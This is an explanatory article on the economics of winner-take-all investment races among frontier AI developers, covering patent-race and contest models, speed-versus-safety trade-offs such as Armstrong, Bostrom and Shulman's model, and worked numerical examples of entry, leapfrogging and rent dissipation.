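# Winner-take-all investment races between AI developers: models, experiments and evidence

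## What a staged investment race is

A staged investment race is a competition in which firms pay, one step at a time, for progress towards a prize that goes wholly or mostly to the first to finish. Economists have studied such races since the late 1970s, at first with patents in mind. In 2026 several economists reworked the theory for developers of frontier AI models. Each developer must repeatedly decide whether to pay for a larger, more expensive model while its rivals face the same decision.

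### The players, the stages and the money

*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) presents a compact version of the game. Two firms compete for one prize. Each must complete two equally difficult stages in order, roughly research and then development. Completing the first stage alone earns nothing. At every moment, a firm chooses whether to stay in the race, which costs a fixed amount per unit of time, and how fast to work, which costs more at higher speeds. It makes both choices knowing how many stages its rival has completed.

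The firm with fewer stages left is the leader, and its rival is the follower. A follower leapfrogs the leader when it overtakes it in one step. A firm preempts a rival when it commits early and the rival stays out or gives up as a result.

Most of the money a firm spends in such a race is a sunk cost, which it cannot recover whether it wins, loses or quits. The entry cost is the part it must spend before making any progress. A race is winner-take-all if the losers get nothing, as when a patent blocks every imitation, and winner-take-most if they get a smaller share of the prize. A larger share for the losers weakens the incentive to hurry, since a firm compares the payoff from finishing first with the payoff from finishing second.

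In the AI version, a stage is a generation of models. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* reproduces an example in round numbers from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic. A developer trains a model for $100 million and earns $200 million from it the next year, while spending $1 billion on its successor. The successor brings in $2 billion the year after, while the next model costs $10 billion. Each model earns twice what it cost to train, yet the company's annual loss grows from $100 million to $800 million to $8 billion. The example is stylised, and it differs from Grossman and Shapiro's game in that a finished generation of models earns revenue, while their intermediate result does not. The developer still faces a repeated decision about investment, and each stage costs far more than the last.

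The investment goes into computing power, staff and data centres. Fortune (2026) lists spending on data centres, chips and cloud services among the reasons AI companies may be slow to reach a profit. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, not all of which develop frontier models, were set to invest over a trillion dollars in AI-related capital across 2025 and 2026, according to Bank for International Settlements (BIS) figures reported by American Banker. Owners can recover some of this money by reselling hardware. But *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, treats AI hardware as specialised equipment that owners would have to sell at fire-sale prices in a bust, so a good part of the cost is sunk in practice.

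Accounts of the prize vary more. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, takes it to be commercial leadership, and the BIS paper a handful of dominant market positions. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe a larger prize that would amount to control of a decisive technology. They write that if progress became extremely rapid, the gaps between companies would probably widen, and the leader might get far enough ahead in strategically important areas to undermine the rest. They call the case for any definite finish line speculative and describe an alternative, a perpetual race in which companies compete to stay ahead.

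When a developer decides again, it also sees its rivals' positions less clearly than a player in the textbook game does. It can try their released models, but the ones they use internally may be better. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this by assuming that new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed period before release. The detection lag is the time between a firm changing speed and its rivals learning of it. The leader's spending can also have a spillover, which means that a follower can copy part of what the leader paid to discover.

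Their model also differs from patent races by including a shared hazard. One firm's progress creates a risk of a disaster that would end every firm's profits. This risk gives even a selfish firm some reason for pacing, which means deliberately advancing more slowly than it could.

### How economists solve the game

Discounting means that the later a prize arrives, the less it is worth today. At 5 percent a year, a prize of 100 that arrives in ten years is worth about 61 now.

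The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event, such as a breakthrough or a disaster, happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's example, a hazard rate of 1 percent a month gives a disaster a probability of about 11 percent over a year. The figure is slightly below 12 percent because each month's 1 percent applies only if the disaster has not already happened. Hazard rates also determine each firm's chance of winning. If one firm's hazard rate of discovery is 3 percent a month and its rival's is 2 percent, and both rates stay constant, the first firm makes the discovery first with probability 3/(3 + 2), or 60 percent.

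Backward induction means solving the last decision first and then working towards the start, taking the later decisions as known. Suppose the prize is 100, each active firm spends 8 a year, its hazard rate of completing whichever stage it is in is 0.2 a year, and the discount rate is 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but the formula for the final stage comes from Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, published in 1983. If both firms have reached the final stage, each can expect

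(0.2 × 100 − 8) / (0.05 + 0.2 + 0.2) ≈ 27.

The numerator is a year's expected winnings minus a year's cost. The denominator is the discount rate plus both firms' hazard rates, because either firm's success ends the race. When a firm is alone in the final stage, the denominator no longer includes its rival's hazard rate of 0.2, so the firm can expect 48.

One step earlier, one firm has finished the first stage and the other has not. The follower can pay 8 a year for a hazard rate of 0.2 of drawing level, which is worth 27. Its expected gain is about 5.3 a year, less than the cost of 8, so it quits. Both firms can foresee this at the start. Whoever completes the first stage will have the rest of the race to itself, a position worth 48, so investing in the first stage brings each firm an expected gain of 0.2 × 48 = 9.6 a year, more than the cost of 8. Both therefore enter, each expecting to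 make about 3.6 overall, and one drops out as soon as it falls behind.

The follower's past spending does not affect its decision to quit, because that money is sunk. An entry cost affects only the decision to enter. A firm with no rival would expect a payoff of 6.4 at the start of this race, so an entry cost of 5 would make entry worthwhile for one firm but not for two.

Strategies that survive this procedure form a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which no firm can gain by changing its own strategy at any point the game could reach. This condition rules out empty threats. For example, the follower above might announce that it will stay in whatever happens, hoping to scare the leader off, but the leader can work out that staying would lose the follower money, so it carries on. Fudenberg and his co-authors impose the condition because without it, they point out, even a follower can preempt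 a leader.

A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which choices depend only on the current positions, not on how they arose. If two developers are level today, each spends the same amount whether they got there through a year of mutual restraint or a broken promise. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, describe this as treating bygones as bygones. They argue that it is practical because it often reduces the number of equilibria, which can be very large, and makes models easier to estimate and simulate.

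The Markov restriction rules out some forms of conditional restraint. The strategy "I will go slowly next month if you went slowly this month" can be part of a subgame perfect equilibrium, but it can be part of a Markov perfect equilibrium only if this month's speed affects the players' positions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* it does, because a firm that speeds up ends up with higher capability, and its rival can react to that.

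A perpetual race has no last stage from which to work backwards. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead starts from the level of technology at which a firm left racing alone would choose to stop. Such a level exists where the danger eventually outweighs the profit from further progress.

### Four questions inside one word

People who say that AI developers are "in a race" may mean that the developers spend too much, that only a few can survive, that they move too fast, or that the result is bad. These are separate claims, as the invented race above shows. If the follower quits after the first breakthrough instead of staying, spending falls from 16 a year to 8, one firm remains instead of two, and the average wait for the finished product rises from 3.75 years to 5. The two firms' combined expected profit rises from about 33 to 48. The longer wait is worse for outsiders who want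 the product soon, but it may relieve those who fear it.

Economists usually measure how much firms spend by rent dissipation, which is the contestants' total spending as a share of the prize's value. If two firms each spend 25 on a prize worth 100, they dissipate half of it. Economists use a contest success function to convert each firm's spending into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. In the simplest form, a firm that accounts for 60 percent of the spending has a 60 percent chance of winning.

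Heavy spending while firms are level does not guarantee that the race will stay competitive, because all but one may later drop out. Fudenberg, Gilbert and their co-authors studied when a patent race stays competitive and when it collapses into a monopoly, and found that the outcome depends mainly on whether a trailing firm can leapfrog the leader.

Speed also rises less than proportionally with spending. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power devoted to research only doubles the pace at a given level of capability. In his calibration, a developer that cuts research from 50 to 25 percent of its computing power takes 22.1 months instead of 18 to make the same progress. The delay is this short partly because the developer's stock of chips keeps growing.

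Whether the outcome is good depends on whose interests count. A firm that beats its rival by a week collects the entire prize, but society gains only from having the innovation a week sooner. *Distributional Competition* (2026) identifies this gap, which pushes firms to invest too much, as the main reason private and social incentives differ in a winner-take-all patent race. Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin (2002), in *Optimal Rules for Patent Races*, accept that much of the effort in a long race is duplicated, but find that a race can still be worth having where the winner's prize is well below the innovation's value to society, or where the race weeds out inefficient firms. Gan compares racing with the common pace that would be best for the developers as a group. This comparison omits both the benefits to customers and any losses that a catastrophe would inflict on outsiders, so the pace that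 is best for developers could be too fast or too slow for everyone else.

### Where the theory came from, and what can test it

Patent-race theory began with Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and work by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980. In these first models, a firm's chance of discovery depended on its current spending, not on what it had learned before. Judd and his co-authors call such environments "memoryless". No firm could be ahead, so in a sense these were not yet races. Fudenberg, Gilbert and their colleagues added accumulated experience in 1983, as did Christopher Harris and John Vickers from 1985, so firms in the models could now lead or follow.

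Contest theory developed separately, from work by Gordon Tullock and others from 1967 onward on rent-seeking, the effort people put into capturing a gain such as a government favour. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) notes that the classic patent race is strategically equivalent to a Tullock contest when firms are patient. A third line of research, on timing games, deals more with when to move than with how much to spend. Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985) is the standard reference for games in which each player fears being second to commit. In wars of attrition, which John Maynard Smith introduced in 1974, each player hopes the other will give up first.

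These models show what would follow if their assumptions held, but they cannot establish that the assumptions do hold. Calibration attaches sizes to the predictions, but those sizes are only as certain as the inputs. Gan takes several targets, including a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he describes his numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The BIS model is calibrated to company accounts and disclosed deals, which are more reliable evidence of the money already committed but cannot show what the technology will eventually be worth.

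Laboratory experiments test behaviour directly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people matched in pairs chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put language models in the same kind of race. An experimenter can vary one feature of a race and hold the others fixed, which nobody can do with an industry. But the experimenter also decides who bears the risk. In the language-model study, only the winner can lose everything, and a firm that finishes behind keeps its earnings however recklessly it played. Behaviour in such a race may not carry over to one where all the firms share the hazard.

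Past technology races involved real firms and real money, but there are few of them, and nobody can rerun one with a rival removed. The AI developers' own record is the most direct evidence, though it shows what they spent and when more reliably than why. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. The remarks fit a model in which each firm would slow down if the others did, but neither speaker had to slow down to make them.

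## How much rivals spend when they decide once

In the simplest models of a race, each firm decides once how much to spend, without seeing its rivals' budgets, and then one firm wins. Models with several stages repeat this decision at each stage, so much of what the simple models predict about the prize, the number of rivals and how spending affects the chance of winning also applies to them.

### When spending buys a chance

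In a Tullock contest, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Suppose the prize is worth V, a firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y. The firm expects to win V × x/(x + Y) and pays x whatever happens. One more unit of spending adds V × Y/(x + Y)² to its expected winnings. That amount shrinks as x grows, so the firm goes on spending until the last unit adds exactly 1. With n identical firms, each stops at

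V(n − 1)/n².

Each firm wins with probability 1/n, so its expected profit before any entry cost is V/n − V(n − 1)/n², which simplifies to V/n². The results below use a prize of 90 and an entry cost of 8.

| Firms | Each spends on the contest | Each nets before entry cost | Each nets after entry cost | Total spending, with entry costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 14.5 | 61 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 84 |
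| 4 | 16.9 | 5.6 | −2.4 | 99.5 |

Three firms enter, because a fourth would lose money. Together they spend 84 against a prize of 90, so rent dissipation is 93 percent. Of the 84, they spend 60 on the contest itself and 24 on entry costs. Leaving out the entry costs would lower rent dissipation to two thirds.

Each additional firm lowers what the others spend but raises total spending. It also takes most of its winnings from existing firms. When the third firm enters, it gains 2 and the other two lose 12.5 each. If the prize has the same value and arrives at the same time whoever wins, the extra spending benefits no one else.

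How much of the prize firms keep as profit depends on how strongly spending affects who wins. Under the simple formula, a firm that spends twice as much as its only rival wins two times in three. If chances depended on the square of spending, the same firm would win four times in five. Two firms competing for a prize of 90 would then spend 45 each, leaving no combined profit.

In an all-pay auction, the highest spender wins for certain and the losers still pay. No pair of fixed budgets can be an equilibrium, because the loser would always rather spend slightly more than the winner or nothing at all. In equilibrium, two firms competing for a prize of 90 each pick a budget at random between 0 and 90, with every amount equally likely. A firm that spends 30 then beats its rival one time in three, so its expected winnings are 30 and it breaks even on average. The same is true of any other amount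 in the range. Each firm spends 45 on average, so their expected total spending equals the prize, though in a single auction they might spend 20 or 170 between them.

Expected spending also equals the whole prize with three or more identical firms, but an entry cost changes the outcome. If two firms enter, each expects only to break even before counting the entry cost, so each expects to lose the 8 it paid to enter. Once one firm has entered, the other therefore does better to stay out, and the first can win by spending almost nothing more. The auction supports fewer firms than the Tullock contest, although its firms would spend more if they did compete. Expected spending also falls short of the whole prize when firms value it differently. If one firm values the prize at 90 and the other at 60, expected spending falls to 50, partly because the weaker firm spends nothing one time in three.

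*The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) uses a bidding contest to model the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. The Bank for International Settlements' calibrated model of AI investment is also a contest. Whether a contest or an auction fits better depends on how reliably the biggest budget produces the best model. If a cheaper method can sometimes beat a larger training run, developers should expect to keep more of the prize than the auction model predicts.

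### Patent races without memory

A patent race adds time to the contest. In the memoryless version, a firm's hazard rate of discovery depends on its budget, not on its past effort. Each firm therefore needs to choose its budget only once, because nothing relevant changes until one of them wins.

In Loury's model, each firm pays x once, at the start, and this buys a hazard rate h for as long as the race lasts. If its rivals' hazard rates add up to a, the firm eventually wins with probability h/(a + h), which is a contest success function with hazard rates in place of spending. Writing V for the value of the prize on the day of discovery and r for the discount rate, the firm's expected profit is

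V × h/(a + h + r) − x.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed when the firm pays. In their model, it spends x per year until somebody wins, on top of a fixed cost F of taking part. Its expected profit becomes

(V × h − x)/(a + h + r) − F.

Loury found that each firm spends less as rivals join, while Lee and Wilde found that each spends more. In an invented example that illustrates the difference, the prize is 100, the discount rate is 5 percent, and a firm's hazard rate is one tenth of the square root of its spending. Spending 25 therefore gives a hazard rate of 0.5 a year.

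| Firms | Each firm's spending if it pays up front | Each firm's yearly spending if it pays as it goes | Its expected total bill if it pays as it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 17.4 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 9.1 | 18.6 | 10.8 |

When firms pay up front, adding a rival makes a little extra effort less likely to decide the race, but that effort costs just as much as before, so each firm invests less.

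When firms pay as they go, adding a rival also shortens the race, so a firm that raises its spending rate pays the higher rate for less time. The added rival therefore lowers the cost of extra effort as well as its benefit. Each firm's spending then depends on how much better it is to win today than to stay in the race. A firm that wins today receives 100 but gives up its place in the race, which has value because the firm might win later. In the example, that place is worth 30 with two firms, 19 with three and 14 with four, so winning today is a gain of 70, 81 or 86. Each firm therefore spends more when it has more rivals.

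The two results differ less than they seem to. In the last column of the table, each firm's expected spending over the whole race falls as rivals join, even though its yearly spending rises, because the race ends so much sooner. In both versions of the example, adding firms raises the industry's total spending and brings the discovery earlier.

An AI developer has both kinds of cost. It commits money to data centres and chips long before it knows whether they will help it win, but it pays salaries and hourly cloud charges only for as long as it continues. We therefore cannot predict from the number of rivals alone whether a developer's annual budget will grow or shrink.

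These calculations also assume that no firm has existing profits to lose. *Innovation by Leaders* (Etro, 2004) adds a firm that already profits from the current technology. If all the firms choose at the same time, this incumbent invests less than each newcomer, because an innovation would replace profits it already has. Economists call this the Arrow effect, after Kenneth Arrow. With enough newcomers, the incumbent stops investing altogether. An AI developer whose next model would mainly take customers from its last one has a similar reason to wait, although its rivals' models may take those customers anyway.

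### Whether too many firms enter

Patent races can waste money in two ways. Loury found that when the number of firms is fixed, each spends more than would be best for the firms together, because it ignores how its spending lowers its rivals' chances. When firms can enter freely, too many do. If doubling a small research budget more than doubles the chance of success, each firm needs a certain minimum size, and entry stops at a finite number of firms, when expected profits reach zero. If returns diminish from the first dollar, a small budget is always worth trying, so entry in his model has no limit unless taking part has a fixed cost.

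Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz reached a related conclusion in 1980, that free entry can lead firms to duplicate too much research, since each firm counts its chance at the prize as a gain even when it has only taken that chance from another firm. Lee and Wilde traced two of Loury's conclusions to the way he specified costs, but excessive entry was not one of them.

However, an innovation is often worth more to society than to the firm that makes it. Etro points out that this pushes firms towards too little research, so the overall effect is ambiguous. *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, by Sah and Stiglitz, describes a market in which total research does not depend on the number of firms and is less than society would want. Excessive entry is therefore most plausible where rivals duplicate each other's work and the winner collects most of the innovation's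 value.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In the models so far, the worst a firm can do by spending more is waste money. Models of AI races add a danger that grows when a firm hurries. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

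A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, so the race is winner-take-all.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. The cut also raises the risk of disaster, but only if that team wins, which happens one time in n. These two effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1. With more teams, each one wins less often, so the added risk from cutting safety matters less to it.

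The table shows the probability of disaster that their formulas give when enmity is 1 and µ is 2. A µ of 2 means that capability can vary by twice as much as safety.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information increases the danger here because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is and takes only as much care as its lead allows, setting safety at its lead divided by enmity, e. A leader that is ahead by 0.5 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.5 when enmity is 1, and complete safety when enmity is 0.5.

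In this model, adding teams can reduce the danger. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, the winner of a larger race is less likely to be weak enough to take risks. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five reduces the probability of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

The result about information does not hold in every model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later paper, models competing states and finds that public information makes the race less dangerous when it reveals a wide gap between them and more dangerous when it reveals a narrow one. On balance, public information is safer than private information in this model, except when the race is highly decisive.

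*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a smaller prize. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give part of any enormous profit to good causes. Losing then hurts less, because some of the winner's profit goes to causes the loser also values. Suppose the winner gives away half, and firms regard the donated money as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. In the paper's formula, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625, and a leader with an advantage of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.5. This works only if firms trust the winner to pay, and it might be hard to hold a firm to its promise once it had become enormously powerful.

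### When firms race at a loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe they call doom. They find that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed, and so raises the probability of doom once somebody achieves AGI.

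The reason resembles the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A firm that moves money from safety to speed gains mainly by winning races its rivals would have won, and a firm with a small share of the industry has many such races to gain. The safety it gives up protects it only when it wins, which is rare, and it is exposed to its rivals' mistakes however careful it is.

An example with invented numbers, not the paper's, reproduces the pattern. A safe victory is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, while every firm loses 100 if doom occurs. The probability of doom equals the share of its resources that the winner put into speed. If every firm put all its resources into speed, the industry's hazard rate of discovery would be 0.2 a year. The discount rate is 5 percent.

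| Firms sharing the resources | Probability of doom if AGI arrives | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm | Probability of doom with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 63 | 9% |
| 2 | 23% | 15 | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | −12 | 28% |

The third column averages over who wins. With five firms, each has a one-in-five chance of being first and a 27 percent chance of suffering a catastrophe, so AGI's arrival is bad for it on average and it would prefer that nobody built AGI. Yet all five continue, because a firm that withdrew would lose its chance at the prize and keep the risk. If AGI then arrived, the firm would expect to lose about 27 instead of 12. Dziuda says in an article by her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they take part, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

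The critical number of firms in the illustration is three. With fewer firms, AGI has a positive expected value for each of them, but with more, they race even though its expected value is negative. The critical number depends on the values chosen for the example, and would be four if the prize were 200 instead of 100.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but lowers the probability of doom only when the number of firms is below this critical number, and raises it above that. In the last column of the table, ten times the resources reduce the probability of doom from 23 to 21 percent with two firms, but raise it from 27 to 28 percent with five.

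This is because extra resources change how much a firm gains by finishing today instead of remaining in the race. With two firms, remaining in the race is valuable because AGI's arrival is good for each of them on average. Extra resources bring that arrival closer, which makes remaining more valuable. A firm therefore gains less by finishing immediately and can put a larger share of its resources into safety. With five firms, each expects to lose by remaining in the race, because a rival may reach AGI first and cause a catastrophe. Extra resources bring that danger closer, so every firm has a stronger reason to finish before the others.

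A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few developers and help in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests in the UChicago Harris article that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can pursue both speed and safety. Predicting the effect of a limit requires knowing whether an industry has more or fewer developers than the critical number. That depends on the size of the prize and the cost of doom, and no precise estimates of either are available.

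The finding about fragmentation also depends on new firms dividing up existing resources, but a new developer may bring new investors and new chips. Gan's model also has each developer choose its research share once. In one case he considers, each developer's work carries its own fixed hazard, so a newcomer adds to the total danger. The share each developer puts into research can then fall as developers join, but total risk still rises in his calibrated cases. The models give different results for how each firm responds to a new rival, much as Loury's model differs from Lee and Wilde's, but more similar results for the industry as a whole.

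Firms can race at a loss even when they are not dividing up a fixed budget. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds this in a model where firms choose when to deploy AGI, and calls the conditions that lead to it the "suicide region". In the model, this region grows as the potential catastrophe becomes more damaging, so fear of catastrophe does not by itself stop the race.

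### What one decision leaves out

All these firms choose a budget or a level of safety once and cannot change it later. Jennifer Reinganum objected early on that the models of Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz are static in this sense. She argued that because a rival may succeed at any moment, a reasonable model must let firms adjust their spending as they learn how the race is going.

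Firms in a memoryless race have little to adjust to, because the only thing they learn along the way is whether somebody has won. AI developers learn much more, such as that a rival has released a stronger model or that their own training run has disappointed, while they still have time to spend more, spend less or give up. The three firms in the Tullock contest commit a total of 84 before they can learn any of this, so the model cannot be used to predict how one firm would respond on learning that another was already halfway to winning.

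## How a lead changes spending in a race with several stages

A firm that falls behind in a race with several stages may give up or try harder, depending on what it would gain from its next success.

### A race solved backwards

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100, which goes to the first to succeed twice. If both finish in the same period, they split it. In each period, the firms decide simultaneously whether to invest. A firm that invests pays c and succeeds with probability 1/2. There is no discounting, and each firm can see how many successes the other has had.

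Backward induction starts at the end, where both firms need one more success. If both invest, there are four equally likely results. A firm may win alone and collect 100, finish level with its rival and collect 50, lose, or find that nobody has succeeded and the period has to be played again. The value T of being tied at this point is therefore

T = −c + ¼ × 100 + ¼ × 50 + ¼ × T,

which gives T = (4/3) × (37.5 − c). Both firms keep investing as long as c is below 37.5.

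One step earlier, the leader needs one success and the follower needs two. The follower cannot win in this period. It can only draw level, and for that it must succeed while the leader fails, which happens one time in four. If it invests until the position changes, its value F is

F = −c + ¼ × T + ¼ × F.

The follower therefore stays in only if c is less than a quarter of T, which is true when c is below 9.375. Tied firms one step from the end would pay up to four times as much per period as a follower would pay to catch up.

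At the start, when neither firm has succeeded, each is equally likely to become the leader, become the follower, reach the final tie or stay where it is. The table gives the solution for two values of c.

| | c = 6 | c = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to each firm at the start | 32.2 | 20.7 |
| Value to the leader | 72.7 | 76 |
| Value to the follower | 6 | 0 (it quits) |
| Value to each firm when both need one more success | 42 | 34 |
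| Expected total spending | 35.6 | 58.7 |
| Expected number of investments, both firms together | 5.9 | 4.9 |

When c is 6, the chance of drawing level is worth 42/4, or 10.5, so the follower stays in. When c is 12, the same chance is worth only 8.5, so the follower quits and a one-step lead ends the contest. The leader is better off when c is 12, even though each attempt costs twice as much, because it no longer has a rival. Total spending rises from about 36 to about 59, but it would have risen to 71 if the follower had stayed.

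Because the follower's exit saves so much, a small rise in cost can leave both firms better off. When c is just below 9.375, the firms together expect to spend 55.6, and the race is worth 22.2 to each at the start. When c is just above 9.375, the follower quits, expected total spending falls to 45.8, and the starting value to each firm rises to 27.1.

Both firms enter the race for any c up to about 20.5, although above 9.375 each knows it will quit if it falls behind. For c between 20.5 and 25, one firm could profit alone but two could not. These limits all rise in proportion to the prize, so if the prize were 200 instead of 100, a follower facing a cost of 12 would stay in.

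### When a tiny lead decides the race

The follower in this example is a whole stage behind. Fudenberg and colleagues showed in 1983 that a much smaller deficit can keep a firm out of the race. In their basic model, a firm's hazard rate of discovery rises with its experience, and all active firms gain experience at the same speed. The race is profitable for one firm, but not for two if both stay until the discovery. If one firm starts before the other, the later firm never enters in the only subgame perfect equilibrium, however short the delay. They call this ε-preemption, after the symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

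The argument again works backwards. Both firms lose money while they are inexperienced and expect to recover it later. If both stayed in, the early starter would be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even against an active rival. It would then never leave, and the follower, still facing a loss, would have to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the leader has no reason to quit in the meantime, and the follower has no reason to keep losing money only to exit later.

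The follower gives up even if it is almost as likely as the leader to make the discovery, because the two firms cannot both profit from staying in the race and the follower has no way to pull ahead.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar result in a model without chance. Two firms take turns paying to move closer to the finishing line, and a firm moves further if it pays more. In his doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers (1985) explains how to solve the game by working out critical distances, starting with the greatest distance a firm could afford to cover in a single turn.

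Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each firm, and covering a distance d in one turn costs d². A firm can then afford to finish in one turn from a distance of 10 or less. If firm A is 8 from the line and firm B is 15 away, B cannot afford to finish in one turn, because that would cost 225. If B moves part of the way, A will finish at its next turn for 64. B therefore gives up, and A can finish more slowly, in two moves of 4 that cost 32 in total instead of 64.

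The firm closer to the finish line does not always win. If the prize were worth 400 to firm B, B could afford to finish from a distance of 15. The prize would still be worth only 100 to firm A, so A could not afford to finish from a distance of 12 and would give up despite being closer. Discount rates and efficiency also matter because they determine what each firm can credibly do next.

If neither firm is far enough ahead at the start, and the prize is worth pursuing, the firm with the first turn immediately advances far enough to make its rival give up. After that it behaves as if it had never had a rival, so competition affects spending only in the first stage. Someone who looked at the industry later would see one firm working at its own pace, and might wrongly conclude that there had never been a race or that the winner's size had given it the market from the beginning.

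### How a follower can overtake

These results depend on the leader being able to stay ahead until the end. Fudenberg and colleagues also studied two ways a follower might leapfrog the leader.

One way a firm that starts behind can take the lead is through luck in an early stage. Suppose the firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on the final product. The more experienced firm is more likely to make that invention first, but if the other firm does, it becomes the new leader and the former leader may quit. This possibility can make it worthwhile for a firm that starts behind to join a race that would not be profitable enough to keep two firms in it to the end.

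The opportunity may not last, however. As the leader gains first-stage experience, it eventually reaches a point where it would stay in the race even if the follower finished that stage first. The follower can no longer hope to drive the leader out, and in some cases it quits then, even though nobody has completed a stage.

The other way is to make progress that the leader cannot see. In their model of a detection lag, firms choose each period to take no steps, one step or two. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Each firm learns its rival's choice only after the period ends. If both reach the finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and they split the prize if they are level.

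Suppose one step costs 8, two cost 20 and the prize is 100. The leader needs one more step, and the follower needs two. If the leader takes one step, the follower can take two and tie. If the leader takes two, the follower's effort is wasted. If both firms' choices were predictable, one firm would gain by changing its choice, so both randomise. In equilibrium, the leader takes two steps 60 percent of the time and one step otherwise, while the follower quits 76 percent of the time and takes two steps otherwise. On average, the follower breaks even and the leader makes 80.

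A follower two steps behind gives up at once, because even its fastest move would still leave it behind. Halving the detection lag halves the deficit from which a follower will compete, so as the lag approaches zero, a smaller and smaller lead is enough to end the race. Better information about rivals can therefore reduce the number of competitors. Fudenberg and colleagues warn against reading too much into the follower's zero profit, because they expect that a follower could make money if discovery were uncertain enough and the lag long enough.

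In this model, a larger prize makes close rivals compete over a longer part of the race and increases the chance that the follower will overtake, but it does not get a firm that is two steps behind to compete again. In the coin-toss race above, a large enough prize gets any follower to compete again, because the leader can fail repeatedly.

A follower can also change its method. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* compares research paths that require the same effort on average and finds that a follower is more likely than a leader to take the riskier one. In the worked example, at a cost of 12, the follower quits if its only option is an even chance of advancing one step. If it could instead pay 12 for a one-in-four chance of completing both steps at once, its average progress would still be half a step per period, but it could win without first drawing level. Staying in would therefore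 be worth 10.8, and the value of the leader's position would fall from 76 to 50.8.

The leader needs only one success, so it gains nothing from a chance of two at once. Followers have more to gain from a gamble because they are behind, so the fact that they take more risks is not enough to show that they are less careful by nature.

### Why leaders often spend more

In the coin-toss race, a firm can only stay in or leave. Grossman and Shapiro let each firm choose its speed as well, and found that a leader always spends more than an active follower. If the follower catches up, both spend more than before.

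An invented example shows the size of these changes. As in the earlier example of a race without memory, the prize is 100, the discount rate is 5 percent, and a firm's hazard rate is one tenth of the square root of its yearly spending, but each firm must now complete two stages. For simplicity, staying in the race has no fixed cost, so the follower never quits.

| Position of the firm | Value of its position | Gain from completing its current stage | Yearly spending |
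|---|---|---|---|
| Level at the start | 18.0 | 35.2 | 3.1 |
| Leader | 53.1 | 46.9 | 5.5 |
| Follower | 5.5 | 24.9 | 1.6 |
| Level in the final stage | 30.4 | 69.6 | 12.1 |

A firm's spending depends on how much its next success would raise the value of its position. The leader's next success would win the prize, while the follower's would only bring it level in the final stage. When the follower catches up, either firm's next success would win the prize and leave the other with nothing, and their combined spending rises from about 7 to 24 a year.

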